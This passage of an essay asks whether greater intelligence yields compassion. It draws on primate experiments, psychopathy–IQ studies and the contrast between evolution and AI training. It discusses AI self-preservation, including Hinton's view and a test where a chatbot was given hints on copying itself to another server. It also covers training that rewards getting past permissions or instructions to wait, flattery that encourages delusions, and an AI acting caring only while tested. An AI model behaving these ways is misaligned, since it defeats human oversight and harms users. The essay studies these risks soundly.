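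Groups within a species also differ. *Chimpanzees behave prosocially in a group-specific manner* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees in neighbouring communities could provide a resource to others at some cost to themselves. They did so more often, and for longer, when group members could reach it, and the more tolerant groups gave more. *Group-specific expressions of co-feeding tolerance in bonobos and chimpanzees* (van Leeuwen, Staes and colleagues, 2023) found that an ape's group predicted its tolerance around food better than its species did. Chimpanzees in different groups have much the same kind of brain, so something about their life together must account for at least part of the difference.

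Sociability doesn't fully explain which animals help others either. Although bonobos are reputed to be gentler than chimpanzees, the adults in *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* did not deliver food in the group task that Burkart and colleagues had used, and younger bonobos delivered only a little. In another test, reviewed in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees*, orangutans were the only apes that handed tools to distressed partners, though they are much more solitary than bonobos and chimpanzees.

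Wild chimpanzees can be extremely violent towards other communities. Males patrol the edges of their territory together and sometimes kill the neighbours they meet. In *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025) found that after males of the Ngogo community in Uganda killed members of neighbouring groups and took over some of their land, the Ngogo females had more young and more of their infants survived. Natural selection can therefore favour males that cooperate to kill outsiders.

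The killing rate varies widely between communities. *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes)* gives 1.38 killings a year for Ngogo and 0.8 for the Rekambo community in Gabon. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that rates in the Taï forest in west Africa have stayed low even when more chimpanzees lived there. Intelligence evidently neither makes chimpanzees kill their neighbours nor prevents it.

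A chimpanzee may groom an injured companion and help to kill a stranger on the same day. The killing suggests that whatever concern chimpanzees have can be limited to their own group, but it does not show that they feel nothing for their companions. Similarly, a crocodile that eats a young crocodile may still defend its own young. Rats and ants also favour their own, but living with one outsider for about two weeks widened the group that rats would help. Wild chimpanzees from hostile communities seldom get the chance to live together in this way.

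### Why an animal helps

Over evolutionary time, species seem to become readier to help when their members depend on one another, as in an ant colony or a marmoset family. Within an animal's own life, familiarity and a tolerant group seem to affect whom it helps. Intelligence can make the help more effective, but these experiments provide no evidence that it makes animals willing to help. This is some evidence against the weak version of value convergence, at least over the range of intelligence found in living primates. We can infer little from it about minds far more intelligent than ours, or about whether greater intelligence would extend any concern an animal already has.

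The experiments are better at showing what an animal is trying to do than why. If a marmoset stops pulling the handle once nobody can reach the food, it was probably pulling so that somebody would eat. But it may not have cared about the others, just as a waiter can bring customers food without caring about them. The marmoset might want the others to be fed for their own sake, or feeding them might simply feel good, as eating does. Either motive would have helped its ancestors raise more young.

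A failed test is also hard to interpret. A raven that keeps its token may not care about its neighbour, may not realise that the neighbour could use the token, or may be waiting for a better partner. Researchers can rule out some of these explanations by giving the ravens more training and a choice of companions.

It would also be useful to see what a helper does when another individual helps first, as with the person who picks up a crying baby. A marmoset that only wants the others to be fed can leave the handle alone while another marmoset holds the board.

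## Intelligence and concern for others among people

Species differ in so many ways that comparing marmosets with chimpanzees can't isolate the effect of intelligence. People are easier to compare because they belong to one species but differ a good deal in how well they reason. If intelligence leads to concern for others, more intelligent people should on average be more caring.

Such a correlation would tell us little about other kinds of minds. Nearly everyone in these studies has a brain that evolved for family life, and grew up with somebody who fed and protected them. If clever people turned out to be kinder, intelligence might only be extending a concern they already had, as Street could say of moral reflection, or a secure childhood might have made them both cleverer and kinder. If they turned out to be no kinder, a believer in value convergence could again reply that they were not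 intelligent enough. But if even brilliant people are too far below a superintelligence to count as evidence against value convergence, kindness among them would be weak evidence for it.

### Psychopathy and IQ

Psychologists have mostly studied the question through unpleasant traits. *Psychopathy* is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse, deceit and impulsiveness, and people have it to different degrees. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed "good intelligence" among its features in 1941, and films have since made the brilliant psychopath a familiar character. Researchers often study psychopathy together with narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cold readiness to manipulate people), and call the three the "dark triad".

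*A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2013) combined 48 samples totalling 10,313 people to study how intelligence relates to narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. It compared an "evil genius" hypothesis, that clever people are more exploitative, with a "compensatory" one, that people manipulate others because they lack the intellect to succeed by more respectable means. The review found little support for either. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits ranged from −0.05 to 0.03, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 means a perfect one.

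They left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, the people psychologists most often assess for psychopathy. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) included both groups and drew on 94 studies with 46,784 people. A later meta-analysis, *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, covers 143 studies and gives almost the same figure for psychopathy.

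The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the more intelligent has less of the trait. If the scores follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, this chance is ½ − arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. With no correlation, it would be 50 per cent.

| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | Chance that the more intelligent person has less of it |
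|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy overall | −0.07 | 52% |
| Callousness and lack of remorse | −0.16 | 55% |
| Superficial charm and manipulation | 0.14 | 46% |
| Impulsive and antisocial behaviour | −0.09 | 53% |
| Machiavellianism | 0.02 | 49% |
| Narcissism | 0.02 | 49% |

The figures for psychopathy and its parts come from Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues, and those for Machiavellianism and narcissism come from *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*. Using IQ scores to guess which of two strangers is more psychopathic would be barely more accurate than tossing a coin.

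Callousness is the trait in the table closest to a lack of compassion, and its correlation with intelligence slightly supports value convergence. But intelligence explains less than 3 per cent of the differences in callousness between people (0.16 squared), and the estimate comes from only a few studies, whose results varied widely. The positive correlation with charm and manipulation is just as uncertain, and the later meta-analysis found no relationship.

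Two smaller sets of data show stronger links. In the later meta-analysis, the pooled original scores from seven studies, covering 966 people, showed a correlation of −0.32 between psychopathy and IQ, which corresponds to 60 per cent in the last column. Most of the seven studies had individually shown only about −0.1. Perhaps each covered too narrow a range of people to reveal the full relationship. But pooling can also create a correlation. If the people in one study had both lower IQs and more psychopathy than those in another, the combined data would show a link even if neither study did. The author trusts the larger analysis more. Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making, reports a correlation of −0.24 between IQ and sadism among 701 people. This is interesting because wanting others to suffer is nearly the opposite of compassion, but the result comes from one organisation's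 sample.

Even a reliable correlation of this size would be hard to interpret. Many psychopathy tests count criminal behaviour, and poverty or bad schooling might lower a person's IQ score and also make crime more likely. In questionnaire studies, intelligent people may be better at seeing which answers look bad and avoiding them. Someone with no psychopathic traits may still do nothing to help others.

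The results also weaken one of Railton's reasons for thinking that ethical and intellectual abilities develop together, namely that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. Psychopaths may have specific deficits, for example in how they direct their attention, but any deficit in general intelligence is very small on average.

### Feeling with others by default and on request

Psychopathy may affect how much people share others' feelings more than how well they understand them. According to *Rational, emotional, or both?*, people with strong psychopathic traits do about as well as others on tasks that tell them to take another person's perspective, but considerably worse when taking that perspective would help and the task doesn't ask for it. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (2022), a meta-analysis, found that different dimensions of psychopathy relate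 differently to cognitive and affective empathy.

Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers, Valeria Gazzola and their colleagues looked for a similar gap in the brain. In a study published in 2013, they scanned 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other people while they watched short films of hands touching in loving, painful, rejecting or neutral ways. The study had three stages, according to Medical News Today. Participants first watched the clips as they would watch a favourite film. The researchers then asked them to watch again and try to feel what one of the actors felt. Finally, the researchers touched the participants' hands in similar ways to see which brain regions were active when they felt the touch themselves.

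A *vicarious* response is activity in those same regions when someone else has the experience. The offenders had weaker vicarious responses than the comparison group when they simply watched, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to feel with the actor.

This suggests that the offenders had much of the ability but did not use it unless somebody asked them to, perhaps because they lacked the motivation. If callousness is like this, making a callous person more intelligent might improve his understanding of other people's pain without making him any more likely to think about it. Another possibility is that some of the offenders usually miss other people's feelings because they are concentrating on something else, and the instruction redirected their attention.

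Brain activity is also an indirect measure of feeling. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, calls the interpretation "somewhat speculative" for this reason. A boxer who has bet against another boxer might vividly imagine the injury when that boxer's hand breaks, and be delighted. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss evidence that autistic people can show the same pattern, with fairly normal vicarious responses when told to empathise but unusual ones otherwise. Autism is not a lack of concern for others, so this pattern alone does not show that someone is callous.

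The University of Groningen (2013) suggested that therapists might help psychopathic patients use the empathy they have, rather than try to build it from nothing. It also noted that nobody yet knew whether these patients could switch empathy on and off to suit the situation. A swindler who could do so would be especially dangerous, because he could share a widow's grief while he won her trust, then stop feeling it before he emptied her account.

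An earlier section raised the possibility that understanding another's feelings requires partly having them, and that having them always produces some concern. The offenders who simply watched the clips are weak evidence against the first idea, if they understood what they were watching. The study could not test the second, because the researchers measured the offenders' brain activity and gave them no chance to help anyone. A useful follow-up would test whether an offender who had just shared an actor's pain on request would give up some money to spare that person another painful touch.

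### Why cleverer groups cooperated more

More intelligent people sometimes treat each other better. *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) found that intelligence had a large long-run effect on cooperation. University students took a test of abstract reasoning and came back two days later to play games for money. The researchers put higher scorers in one room and lower scorers in another without telling them why, and almost nobody guessed.

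One of the games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated, each got 48 points, and if both cheated, each got 25. If only one cheated, the cheater got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round, the pair had a 0.75 chance of playing another, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Each player then started a new match with a new partner.

The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began with similar cooperation rates. The rate rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring groups and stayed at about 40 per cent in the others.

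The researchers then ran sessions in which the chance of another round was only 0.5. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one high-scoring session where it rose. Players could have sustained cooperation in either version, since these payoffs require only a 0.08 chance of another round, but shorter matches make it riskier to start cooperating. Suppose every player either always cheats, or cooperates until the partner cheats and then stops. We can work out from the payoffs that a player who expects a match to last four rounds should start by cooperating if at least 16 per cent of the others will do the same. If the player expects two rounds, that threshold rises to 38 per cent. If the higher scorers had cooperated mainly because they cared about their partners, halving the expected length of a match should not have made so much difference.

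Proto and colleagues traced the gap between the groups largely to one kind of mistake. Lower scorers were more likely to cheat right after a round in which both players had cooperated. This gained them 2 points at once but usually lost them many more later. The researchers compare it to *goal neglect*, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. Higher scorers answered cheating with cheating at least as often as lower scorers did. In a different game, where ending cooperation brought no immediate gain, both groups soon cooperated and kept cooperating.

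The players' own accounts of their motives also fit this explanation. When the researchers asked them afterwards whether they had cooperated because it was the right thing to do or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. Such answers are not very reliable. A better comparison comes from other sessions, in which the researchers grouped people by *agreeableness*, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust. The more agreeable groups cooperated about 10 percentage points more in the first round, before anyone had learned how the others played, but most of this advantage later faded. The more intelligent groups started out no more cooperative than the others and became much more so with practice. We would expect kindness to affect how people treat a stranger from the beginning, and skill at the game to show as they learn.

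In a follow-up study, *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players how intelligent their partners were. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell, because the more intelligent players had less trust in partners of lower ability. In some versions of another game, in which both players gained by coordinating but each preferred a different outcome, the more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome. This means that their good behaviour in the original experiment depended on what they expected from their partners, as it would for Kant's intelligent devils, though it doesn't mean that they were selfish.

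### Generosity and wider concern

Some evidence does link intelligence to generosity. Proto and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by Stephen Burks and others that used a *trust game*, in which one player can send money to another, who then decides how much to return. Players with higher IQ scores sent more, which could have been a good investment if they correctly expected the money to come back. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for how much they returned, because the game was played only once and they had nothing to gain by returning money. The more intelligent players returned more than others did when their partner had sent a lot, but less when their partner had sent little. They seem to have valued fairness between people who treat each other well, which is not the same as wanting to relieve somebody's suffering.

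Concern for animals is a better test, since animals cannot return a favour. In 2007 Catharine Gale and colleagues reported that, among 8,170 British people, those with higher IQ scores at the age of ten were more likely to be vegetarian at 30. The odds rose by 38 per cent for each standard deviation of IQ (about 15 points), and by 20 per cent after the researchers allowed for sex, social class and qualifications. We would expect this if reasoning widens people's concern, as Singer argues.

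The link may have other explanations. Intelligent people may read more about nutrition and give up meat for their health, or they may have friends among whom vegetarianism is normal. Adjusting for class and qualifications removes only part of these influences. A third of the vegetarians said that they ate fish or chicken. The great majority of highly intelligent people in the study ate meat. Only 4.5 per cent of the whole group were vegetarian, and a 38 per cent increase in the odds would raise that share to about 6 per cent.

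People now kill around 1.5 billion pigs a year for food. Pigs are clever and sociable, and they struggle to escape the carbon dioxide that many slaughterhouses use to stun them. Yet most people who eat pork are not callous. Someone who eats bacon may also pay for an operation on an elderly dog and cry when it dies. How far people's compassion extends depends on habit, familiarity and convenience as well as on what they know about an animal's capacity to suffer.

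Ignorance can't fully explain how people treat farmed animals. Scientists know more about distress in pigs than ever before, and meat producers use some of this knowledge to keep pigs calm before slaughter, partly because stress spoils the meat. A defender of value convergence could say that people have not yet thought the matter through. Many have never seen a slaughterhouse, and some sincerely doubt that a pig's suffering matters as much as a dog's. Concern for farmed animals has also grown in some places. For example, the European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens in 2012.

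## How the making of AI differs from the evolution of animals

When people come to care about hens, they are probably extending a concern that their ancestors evolved for children, mates and companions. A language model has no such ancestors, so anything it has like concern for others, greed or fear came from its training. Animals are therefore a guide to AI only where training resembles evolution in the relevant way.

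### Survival, prediction and approval

In *The space of minds* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, compares the pressures that shaped animal and AI minds. Animals have bodies to protect in a dangerous world, and those that leave more surviving young pass on more of their genes. Karpathy thinks these pressures gave animals fear, anger and strong drives for power, status and reproduction. Social life added bonds, alliances and the ability to work out what others are thinking.

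Developers make a language model in stages. First, a network of adjustable numbers processes a huge amount of human writing and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After each prediction, a training program changes the numbers slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. Then the developers give the model problems to solve and reinforce whatever led to a good score. Companies also test different versions on large numbers of users, and tend to keep those that bring more people back each day.

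| Process | What changes | Signal | Material | Result, according to Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Surviving descendants | Bodies among predators, rivals and companions | Fear, ambition, curiosity, bonds |
| Text prediction | The network's numbers | Probability given to the actual next word | Human writing | An imitator of almost any kind of writer |
| Training on tasks | The network's numbers | Score on each problem | Sets of problems | Guessing what will earn the reward |
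| Testing on users | Which version the company keeps | Approval and return visits | Conversations | Flattery |

An animal dies if it fails at any task its life depends on, so natural selection keeps all the abilities animals need to survive up to a minimum standard. Karpathy thinks language models have been so uneven partly because they face no such penalty. They have been able to handle hard problems but not to count the r's in "strawberry".

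Andrej Karpathy told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals (Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, 2025). A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, an ability that evolution must have built in. Language models start by imitating what people have put on the internet, a process Karpathy calls "crappy evolution". Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning more than it passes on knowledge, since a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy replied that a network trained to predict text also develops general methods for solving problems, as well as picking up facts. He would like to remove some of the facts and keep the methods, which he calls a "cognitive core".

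Such a core would be an interesting case for value convergence, because it could reason well but would have lost much of the human record from which it might have learned kindness. Today's methods also need not be permanent. Karpathy thinks developers could and should make their ghosts somewhat more like animals.

Of these pressures, user approval looks most like a pressure towards compassion, since people usually prefer a considerate assistant to a rude one. Karpathy writes that a model "deeply craves an upvote", although a model's flattery doesn't prove that it craves anything. People can also approve of things that are bad for them. A man who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him may rate an assistant highly for agreeing, whereas a friend who cared about him would risk making him angry by disagreeing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* cites cases of psychosis and suicide in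 which a chatbot had encouraged the person's delusions or despair.

### Why an AI might have no drives

In that paper, published in August 2026, Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues from the difference in origin that AI will not try to dominate us. The argument has four steps:

1. Living things have to maintain themselves, so natural selection gave them drives.
2. AI systems do not maintain themselves, and people select them for usefulness, so they have no drive to survive or dominate.
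3. Language models absorb human values from text, along with human knowledge.
4. No agent can examine every possibility, so an intelligent agent needs values to pick out what is worth considering.

Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, and that it is wildly implausible that an AI would destroy humanity to make paperclips.

The first step starts with the living cell, which constantly rebuilds its own parts, using food and expelling waste, and dies if it stops. This is called *autopoiesis*, or self-production. Animals evolved a dislike of bitter tastes, which makes them reject poisonous berries before the berries can harm them. Heylighen borrows the term *vicarious selector* for such a mechanism, because it stands in for natural selection, which would eliminate an animal only after it ate the berries. Hunger, pain, fear and attachment are also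 vicarious selectors. Organisms also compete for food and mates, so selection often favoured those that grabbed resources and pushed rivals aside.

Unlike an animal, a language model does not rebuild itself. Staff maintain the electricity and cooling its data centre needs, and if the power fails, the model stops. Its goals come from users. Developers and customers keep the systems that please them, so Heylighen expects competition between AI systems to make them submissive rather than ambitious.

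He seems to be right about hunger, but an agent may seek resources without being hungry, for the reasons Bostrom gave. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, makes the same point about survival in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026). He says that any agent clever enough to set itself subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals we gave it.

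Hinton went further, saying of AI systems that "they want to survive like we do". The magazine's reporter doubted his example, in which the chatbot had instructions to pursue its goal at all costs and text explaining how it might copy itself to another server. A system could follow such hints without caring whether it survived. If shutting a system down would complete its task, a system for which survival was only a subgoal should accept the shutdown, but one with a survival instinct like ours would resist. This difference might not matter to people harmed by a system trying to stay on, but it should matter to developers, because changing the task would remove a subgoal and leave an instinct in place.

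Training may also reward persistence. Suppose a task has 20 obstacles and the system earns a reward only if it gets past all of them. A system that gets past each obstacle 90 per cent of the time will finish 12 per cent of its tasks (0.9 to the power of 20). At 99 per cent, it will finish 82 per cent. Training will therefore strongly favour whatever gets the system past obstacles. Many of these will be things like broken links and faulty code, but others may be a missing permission or an instruction to wait. Unless developers penalise the system for getting round those too, they will be rewarding it for doing so. This calculation concerns only what the reward favours, and a well-designed reward could favour stopping to ask.

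Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that could copy themselves without human help. If the copies varied, those that were best at spreading would become more common, whether or not anyone found them useful. They might then compete with people for electricity. He therefore advises against giving AI agents the ability to replicate. Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, also consider whether AI development might come to resemble natural selection closely enough to make AI selfish. On this view, the kind of selection that people impose protects us, but people could change it without making the systems more intelligent.

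### Kindness and cruelty in human text

Heylighen illustrates his third step by asking how a language model would complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is". He argues that it will produce something like "morally wrong", because most authors write what their readers will find acceptable. A model that learns to continue human writing will therefore give ethical answers by default.

But people also write war memoirs, ransom notes and abusive comments, and many novels need a convincing villain. Suppose that a model's training text has many scenes in which a guard hears a prisoner crying. In 70 per cent of them the guard helps, and in the rest he laughs. If the model gives a probability *q* to helping, its average penalty under the usual scoring rule is

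−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln (1 − *q*)

The model's average penalty is lowest when *q* is exactly 0.7. A model that predicted every guard would be kind would do worse, because it would get a large penalty for each cruel one. If the preceding pages show that this guard is a sadist, the best prediction is that he will laugh. Training on text prediction therefore rewards a model's ability to predict how both kind and cruel people behave, which is a form of cognitive empathy.

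This fits Karpathy's description of the model as a shape-shifter that can imitate any part of its training text. Given the opening words "The general told his officers that killing innocent people is", a model might end the sentence very differently from Heylighen's example. The voice a finished assistant usually adopts depends a good deal on later training. Heylighen accepts that models need this training and that users sometimes get around it.

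Text also records ambition and the fear of death. If a model can absorb kindness from text, it could absorb these as well, without ever having been hungry or mortal. Boudry (2026), in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, recalls the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which the ship's computer pleads with the astronaut who is shutting it down. Boudry writes that the computer wants to live, or at least performs the wish convincingly. Language models have learned from many pleas of this kind. If a model in control of real equipment acted out such a scene, it could do as much damage as if it were really afraid.

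Heylighen distinguishes the "inherent values" of organisms from the "acquired preferences" of AI, which he thinks are less persistent and forceful. This distinction supports the second step of his argument, because a model trained on text about ambition need not be ambitious, but it weakens the third. If the preferences a model acquires from text are too weak to make it seek power, they may also be too weak to make it merciful when mercy interferes with its task. Like the crate-counting program, a model can have the right moral information without that information affecting its decisions.

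### What the frame problem establishes

Heylighen describes the *frame problem* in AI research as the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter to a decision. A chess game of 60 turns, with about 30 possible moves at each turn, could follow around 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, sequences of moves. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2,000 forms. No computer could check them all, so an intelligent agent has to ignore almost everything. Heylighen argues that values make this possible by directing attention to what matters. An animal, for example, notices a twig cracking behind it and overlooks thousands of leaves.

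Language models avoid the problem by going straight to plausible next words. They learned what is plausible from people, so Heylighen thinks they learned what is relevant and what is acceptable together. If a model that had discovered how to turn living tissue into paperclips were asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible, it would still never suggest feeding people into the machines. Nothing in human writing makes that a sensible next step except, he concedes, discussions of the paperclip example.

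He also thinks that an AI obsessed with one goal would be helpless. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, rust, sunspots, nesting birds and so on without end. Its remedies would interfere with each other. For example, replacing wooden beams with metal ones to stop termites would lead to more rust.

Heylighen's own example of chess shows a gap in this argument. Chess programs beat every human player without examining all possible games because they estimate which moves are worth examining. Some programs learned to do this entirely from the results of games against themselves. They rate a position higher when the king is safe or a rook has an open line, but none of their values is moral. The frame problem therefore shows that an intelligent agent needs some values to guide its search, but those values can all serve a single goal.

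An agent can be dangerous without removing every obstacle. A property company can't list everything that might delay a new hotel, but it can still buy the land and evict the tenants. People who can switch a machine off would be among the easier obstacles to notice.

Heylighen's argument does help us judge which kinds of AI are likely. An AI trained to imitate human writing will start out with a sense of what is relevant that is much closer to ours than a randomly chosen mind's would be. He warns that forcing such a system to maximise one measure would make it less flexible and encourage it to exploit loopholes. Developers take a step in that direction when they train a model heavily on scored tasks, though a model trained on many kinds of task is still far from one that cares only about making paperclips.

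### Appetite and indifference

If intelligence does not make an agent kind, we have no reason to think that it makes an agent aggressive. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued this in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that intelligence no more creates an urge to dominate than horns do, and that people associate intelligence with this urge because our ancestors were primates who used intelligence to gain status. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight over mates. Zador and LeCun suspect that this difference has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

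Zador and LeCun argue that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve by natural selection, so it can serve whatever goals people give it. In the online version of *The Selfish Machine*, they write that even a brilliant AI could "idly sit there, doing nothing". Anyone who accepts that intelligence doesn't automatically bring compassion should accept this too. But their conclusion that robots will remain under our command doesn't follow. Developers would still have to give a system the goals they intended, and a system with slightly different goals might get in our way without wanting to rule anyone.

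A shark bites a swimmer out of appetite, by mistake, or perhaps to defend itself. The AI that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear would harm people because they were in the way or because it had a use for something they needed, not because it had an appetite for them. A farmer who keeps hens in bare cages is more like this AI than a shark is, since he usually doesn't want the hens to suffer and chooses the cages because they are cheaper.

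Suppose that three people are swimming across the crate-counting program's direct route to the warehouse, and that the boat's wake would drown them. The direct route has a 0.9 chance of bringing back ten crates, so it scores 9. A detour has a 0.89 chance, so it scores 8.9. The program takes the direct route and drowns three people because that route scores 0.1 higher. Unlike a cruel program, it would not go out of its way to drown them. If a fallen crane blocked the direct route, the program would take the detour and the swimmers would be safe.

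Very slight concern would also save them. If the program counted each death as a loss of 0.05 crates, the direct route would score 8.85 and the program would take the detour. However, slight concern prevents harm only when the program can avoid the harm with little loss to its goal. If the detour lowered the chance of success to 0.5, each death would have to count as a loss of more than 1.33 crates for the program to take it.

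This distinction affects how people might protect themselves. A swimmer can stay out of the water where sharks hunt, and a shark that has just eaten may lose interest. The crate-counting program counts its hundredth crate as much as its first, and it could endanger people wherever it found crates. But a harbour master could change the program's route by imposing a large enough penalty for drowning people, provided the program could not evade it.

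### Octopuses, bears and human costumes

In his essay "Gentleness and the artificial Other" (2024), Carlsmith uses two documentaries to think about meeting minds unlike our own. In *My Octopus Teacher*, the filmmaker Craig Foster dives in a South African kelp forest every day until a wary octopus reaches out and touches his hand. Later she rides on his hand and sits on his chest while he strokes her. *Grizzly Man* is about Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among bears in Alaska, petting them and saying he would die for them. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend.

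One of the men who cleared the site thought Treadwell had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Werner Herzog, who directed the film, looked at the bears' faces in Treadwell's footage and saw only a "half-bored interest in food", and no kinship or mercy. Carlsmith also recalls a woman who loved a man so strongly that she took a long time to realise he did not love her back.

The comparison with a predator illustrates that our affection for another mind is not evidence that it cares about us. Foster could have been wrong about whether the octopus cared about him without much risk, because an octopus of that kind posed little danger to him. The same mistake was dangerous for Treadwell, and it would be dangerous for people dealing with an AI much more powerful than themselves.

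In other respects the bear is a misleading model. Carlsmith expects AI systems to seem more human than they are, since developers train them to seem human and the systems may have their own reasons to exaggerate the resemblance. A bear has little idea what a person is thinking, but a superintelligent AI, Carlsmith writes, could know us better than our friends or parents do. If it had no compassion, it would be more like a swindler who notices that a widower is lonely than like a bear. A bear's indifference is at least fairly easy to recognise, although Treadwell failed to see it.

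Carlsmith's shortest argument for worrying about AI is that it would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than ours. He calls this argument "very far from airtight", partly because people build AI. That gives them a chance to train it and correct it afterwards, which nobody had with the bears in Alaska.

Carlsmith also thinks that Herzog may have made the bears seem too blank. A mother grizzly looks after her cubs for two or three years, but nobody could tell that from her stare at a camera. He thinks writers on AI risk can make a similar mistake when they describe a dangerous AI as an empty machine. Murderers and enemy soldiers have inner lives, and an AI might also have feelings of its own and still have no concern for ours.

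### Hinton's mothers

Hinton does not expect intelligence to produce compassion, so he wants developers to build compassion into AI. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that clever AI systems would soon try to stay alive and gain more control. He said keeping them submissive would not work, because they would be much smarter than us. He suggested giving them something like maternal instincts, so that "they really care about people". A baby and its mother are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He admitted he did not know how to create such instincts technically.

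He has since repeated and expanded the proposal. University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?* reports that he wants a maternal AI to protect people from systems that don't care about them, so he evidently doesn't expect every system to be motherly. At a science festival in Tenerife on 20 October 2026, he compared AI to a tiger cub that will grow up, and said AI was too useful to get rid of. Magdaleno (2026), in *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre*, reports his answer to the worry that an AI could rewrite its own code. He said a mother whose baby cries at night may want to sleep, but she would not want to lose the instinct that gets her up, because she knows the baby would suffer.

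Häggström's paperclip maximiser keeps its goal for much the same reason, and an AI with a faulty instinct would keep that instinct too. Yudkowsky once imagined an AI whose makers told it to maximise human happiness. It measured happiness by counting smiles, so it filled the universe with tiny smiling faces. An AI "mother" that judged her children's welfare in this way would also keep doing so.

LeCun called Hinton's idea a simplified version of his own, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun*. LeCun wants to hard-wire AI systems so that they can only pursue the objectives people give them, within limits that include submission to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives some of his simpler rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. Submission and empathy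 can conflict. If a user asked for help frightening his former wife, an obedient system would help him, but an empathetic one would refuse.

In an earlier design, LeCun suggested that a system could feel "good" when it perceived joy in people nearby. *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* is a critical reply to the design. One difficulty is that such a system would want to perceive joy, and might find it easier to make people look happy than to help them.

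Other critics dislike the relationship that Hinton describes. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that it was "the wrong way to frame it", and that AI should preserve human dignity and agency. Babies have little agency, and a loving mother will take a knife away from a child who wants to keep it. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI. But the weaker partner may eventually have nothing to offer, whereas a mother's instinct to care doesn't depend on what her baby can give.

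TechCentral.ie calls Hinton's maternal metaphor sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as feminine. Developers could aim for care without modelling it on mothers. In the primate experiments, the species readiest to give food unprompted were those in which others help the mother look after infants, so a marmoset that carries another's baby may be a better model for AI. Maternal instincts also tend to favour a mother's own young and can be temporary. A grizzly with cubs is especially dangerous to hikers, and a crocodile may drive off the young she guarded last season. Hinton's proposal requires an instinct that covers everybody's children and doesn't fade as they grow up.

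Developers would also need a way to tell whether they had succeeded. Under natural selection, a mother's care was hard to fake, because an infant whose mother only seemed to care was more likely to die, whether or not anybody was watching. Developers, however, mostly judge a system by how it behaves in training and tests. Hinton warned in Tenerife of a "Volkswagen effect", named after the company whose cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. An AI that could tell when it was being tested might act as though it cared about people until the test ended.

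## Tests of whether more capable AI systems are more considerate

Being considerate involves several different things, so a test can mislead researchers about an AI's motives even if the AI doesn't try to cheat. Suppose a hotel manager hears that a guest has collapsed in her room. He may know that he ought to help. He may also send up a kind note, waive her bill, or sit with her until the ambulance comes. Anyone who would sit with her could probably write the note too, but many people who write good notes would not sit with her.

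Tests of language models differ in the same way. Some researchers ask a model which action is right, and some ask people how compassionate its replies sound. Others let the model keep or share points in a game, and a few observe how it treats colleagues while it works. A model could do well on any one of these tests and badly on the rest.

"More capable" is ambiguous too. Developers can make a model larger, train a newer one on different material, or let it reason longer before it answers. They often make all of these changes at once, so a change in behaviour may come from any of them.

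### Knowing the right answer

Language models are good at recognising what people consider right. We would expect this if they absorb human values from text, as Heylighen claims in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o about infecting people with tumours was an informal test of this ability.

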